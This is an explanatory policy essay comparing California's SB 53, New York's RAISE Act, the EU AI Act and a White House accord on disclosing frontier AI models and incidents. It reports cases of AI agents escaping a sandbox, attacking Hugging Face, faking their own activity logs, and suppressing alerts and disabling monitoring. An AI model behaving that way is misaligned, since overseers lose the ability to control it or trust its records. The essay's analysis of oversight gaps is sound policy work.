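- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
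- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The public can report incidents too, through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But incident reports, like the summaries about internal models, are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

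Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish the required basic report wouldn't face this fine.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give each person who makes one monthly updates.

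SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who happens to see a model attacking a water plant may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. SB 53 also does not list journalists or independent researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures.

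### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's index of the law gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, so nobody has to comply with it yet.

Much of the text is nearly identical to SB 53, but one important difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off its final conclusion.

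The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also creates a register. A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The statement names the developer's owners and people the office can contact. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. It can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a required statement, and it charges developers for the cost of running the system.

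The office may also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. This could be the most useful part of the law, because officials could respond to a new kind of quiet deployment without waiting for the legislature. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection like California's.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

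The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches that threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The notice can therefore come well before release for a model that a company plans to sell in the EU. The Commission must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets and confidential information.

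The Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. They have to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their case that the model is safe.

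Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Kwon and Casper note that these duties apply throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

The duties started on August 2, 2025, but the Commission got its main enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. For models that were on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

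### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

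None of these deadlines is for telling the public about a model. The auditors could still matter, because California's legislature dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no statutory penalty, though a company that falsely claimed to be keeping one might be sued for deceiving the public.

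### Five quiet deployments

The table shows how these rules apply to five ways of deploying a model quietly. In each case, the model is assumed to be above the computing thresholds, and its developer is assumed to be large and to have signed the EU Code. New York's duties are the same as California's for this purpose, but start in 2027.

| Deployment | California | EU | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
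| Anonymous preview through a router | Public report, unless the preview is mainly for evaluation | Notification and Model Report | The AI Office; the public may see a report that doesn't mention the codename |
| Changed safety filter | New report only if this counts as a substantial modification | Updated Model Report if the change undermines the safety case | Possibly the AI Office; often nobody |
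| Model built into another firm's product | Report when the developer first supplies the model | Model Report, plus technical documents for the product's maker | The public learns about the model, but not necessarily which products use it |
| Internal use only | Confidential summary every three months by default | Safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Only the authorities |
| Access for selected partners | Public report, unless the partners are mainly evaluating the model | Model Report if this counts as putting the model on the market | The public, unless the exception applies |

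Anonymous previews are the hardest to classify. A developer could argue that it put a model on OpenRouter to get feedback, so the main purpose of the release was evaluation. That seems implausible when programmers are using the model for ordinary work and sending it trillions of tokens, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to identify the main purpose. Even if the developer has to publish a report, the law doesn't require the report to list the model's public codenames, so users of the preview might not realise that it describes the model they are using.

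The router's operator knows who made the model but has no duty to disclose it. The New York law doesn't treat companies that only host or build on others' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that sells a customer-service assistant running on Corvid's model therefore has nothing to report under the law.

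Releases to selected partners are easier to classify. The companies in Project Glasswing did more than evaluate Claude Mythos Preview; they used it to find flaws in their own software. If Mythos was above the threshold, California law probably required Anthropic to publish at least a summary of its risk assessments. Anthropic's 244-page system card went well beyond that requirement.

California's summaries on internal use can be much less useful because of their timing. Anthropic started using Mythos internally 42 days before announcing it. If a model with the same gap entered internal use on a random day in a 91-day reporting period, a summary would fall due before the announcement about 46% of the time (42/91). In the other 54% of cases, the public would hear about the model before the next summary was due.

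### Gaps in the rules for internal models

In a January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper compared the three laws and a proposed federal law, and identified three gaps in how the laws treat internal models. The provisions they criticise in California's law and the RAISE Act are still in the texts described here.

The scope of the rules is unclear. Both state laws require a developer's framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The meaning could depend on how many employees use the model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on it. A model can also go from an experiment to something the whole company depends on without anyone formally deciding to deploy it.

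Kwon and Casper think internal use is usually enough to bring a model under the EU AI Act, because a company that builds a model into a working system for its own use may count as having put the model on the market. But they also expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general framework for an internal model, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. If internal use does count as putting a model on the market, the company would seem to owe the Model Report as well. The Commission or a court may have to settle this.

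Fixed reporting dates are another problem, since internal models can change every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and giving it new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company may not have to tell anyone until the next summary. Staff can also make several versions of the model for different jobs, and each version then develops separately.

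Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, since it has no customers to complain about it. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register partly solves this problem by listing developers, but it doesn't list their internal models.

Neither state law includes an independent way to check the summaries developers send, which give their conclusions without the test results behind them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more positive about California's approach, in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies can check their claims. But they write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

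*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, aims to make the summaries more useful. The report, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require plans for managing the risks of internal use and reports on those risks. It proposes a single format that would satisfy all three. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a report arguing that this was safe. Details about threats from the company's own staff would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

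This is stricter than California's wording, which requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. The law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be, or require a new one for each model. A report tied to the start of internal use would also have reached officials about six weeks before the Mythos announcement, regardless of when the quarter ended.

### What counts as a substantial modification

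A developer releases a new model only occasionally but may change an existing one every few weeks. California's SB 53 requires a new public report only if the change is substantial, and both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave that decision largely to the developer. Most silent updates are changes that the developer has decided are not substantial.

Neither law defines the term. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer is then legally bound to follow that description. This is better than having no rule, but the developer can choose criteria that are very convenient for itself.

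Suppose Corvid's model scores 20% on a hacking test, and each monthly update adds four points. Under Corvid's framework, an increase of ten points is substantial.

- If Corvid compares each version with the previous month's, no update ever reaches ten points. After a year, the score is 68% and Corvid hasn't published a new report.
- If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it has to publish a report after every third update, or four in a year.

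Both rules use the same test and the same ten-point threshold, so an outsider reading the framework could easily miss the difference between them. SB 53 doesn't require Corvid to choose the second rule.

It is also unclear what counts as the model. A developer could remove a safety filter and argue that the model itself hadn't changed, even though that may be the most important change for someone who wants help with an attack. The EU Code handles this better because it requires a provider to consider whether its safety case still holds. It also lists new tools and more computing power for answering requests as reasons to update a Model Report.

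But the provider still judges whether a change is material, and small changes could add up without any of them triggering an update. Regulators could reduce this discretion by setting thresholds for changes in behaviour, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, and by requiring comparisons with the last reported version.

### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

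OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

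The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it's unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. But if a developer can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its framework means, the framework doesn't constrain it much. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons, but it is hard to say when a clarification becomes a change.

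The Hugging Face attack apparently didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rule. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text appears to exclude only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. For disclosure to be required, the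 state would still have had to conclude that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Those investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, could do their work only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events within an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity earlier, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A mandatory incident report would not necessarily have covered the earlier activity or the safeguards either, since SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description, and the reason the incident qualifies.

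Attorney General Rob Bonta used other powers. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Bonta also says OpenAI failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

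The lawsuit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a much older legal idea that covers threats to the general public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The court hasn't decided who is right.

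So California can sue a developer over an incident that the developer didn't have to report under SB 53. But a lawsuit comes months after the harm, and this one followed an attack that Hugging Face had detected on its own and OpenAI had announced. Bonta would have had more trouble suing over an incident that nobody had disclosed.

The public also can't easily tell whether developers are reporting what they should. According to Boone, OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This might count as a critical safety incident, depending on the details. Any report OpenAI made to the state would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it made one.

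### Objections to wider duties

California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version, and excludes models below the computing threshold. The legislature was responding to the most common objection to reporting requirements, that their cost could crush small companies. Developers that meet both thresholds can probably afford to write a report, especially as most of them already publish system cards.

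Exempting smaller developers also has a drawback, because a model can be dangerous however little money its developer makes. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. SB 53 requires developers of any size to report incidents involving models above the computing threshold, but only encourages reports about models below it. Making those reports compulsory too would be a sensible compromise, since a company without a serious incident would have almost nothing to do.

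Large companies have a stronger case when they complain about duplication, because they may soon have to describe the same model in three different ways to authorities in California, New York and the EU. The common format that Maheshwari and colleagues propose would help. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one is adopted.

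Another objection is that nobody will read the paperwork companies produce. But people outside government can read published documents without being hired to do so. The Midas Project, for example, made its allegation by comparing OpenAI's published framework with the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The objection is much stronger for internal models, because far fewer people can read confidential summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest also requiring the underlying test data, but this would help only if the state had people who could understand it.

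Wider duties could also discourage useful research if developers had to file a report for every experiment. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on or uses sensitive systems. Regulators would struggle to check this from outside. The alternative is a threshold for the computing power used to run the model, which is easier to verify but could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

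Some critics think AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues agree that acting too soon could lock in bad policies, but warn that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They see disclosure as a way to gather evidence for better laws. This is a good reason to start with reports instead of bans, but that approach works only if the reports cover the incidents lawmakers need to learn from. California's rule missed the biggest incident of its first year.

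After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had earlier opposed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required annual outside audits, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI has already had to disclose an embarrassing incident, so it has an obvious interest in making its competitors disclose theirs, but that doesn't make the request a bad one.
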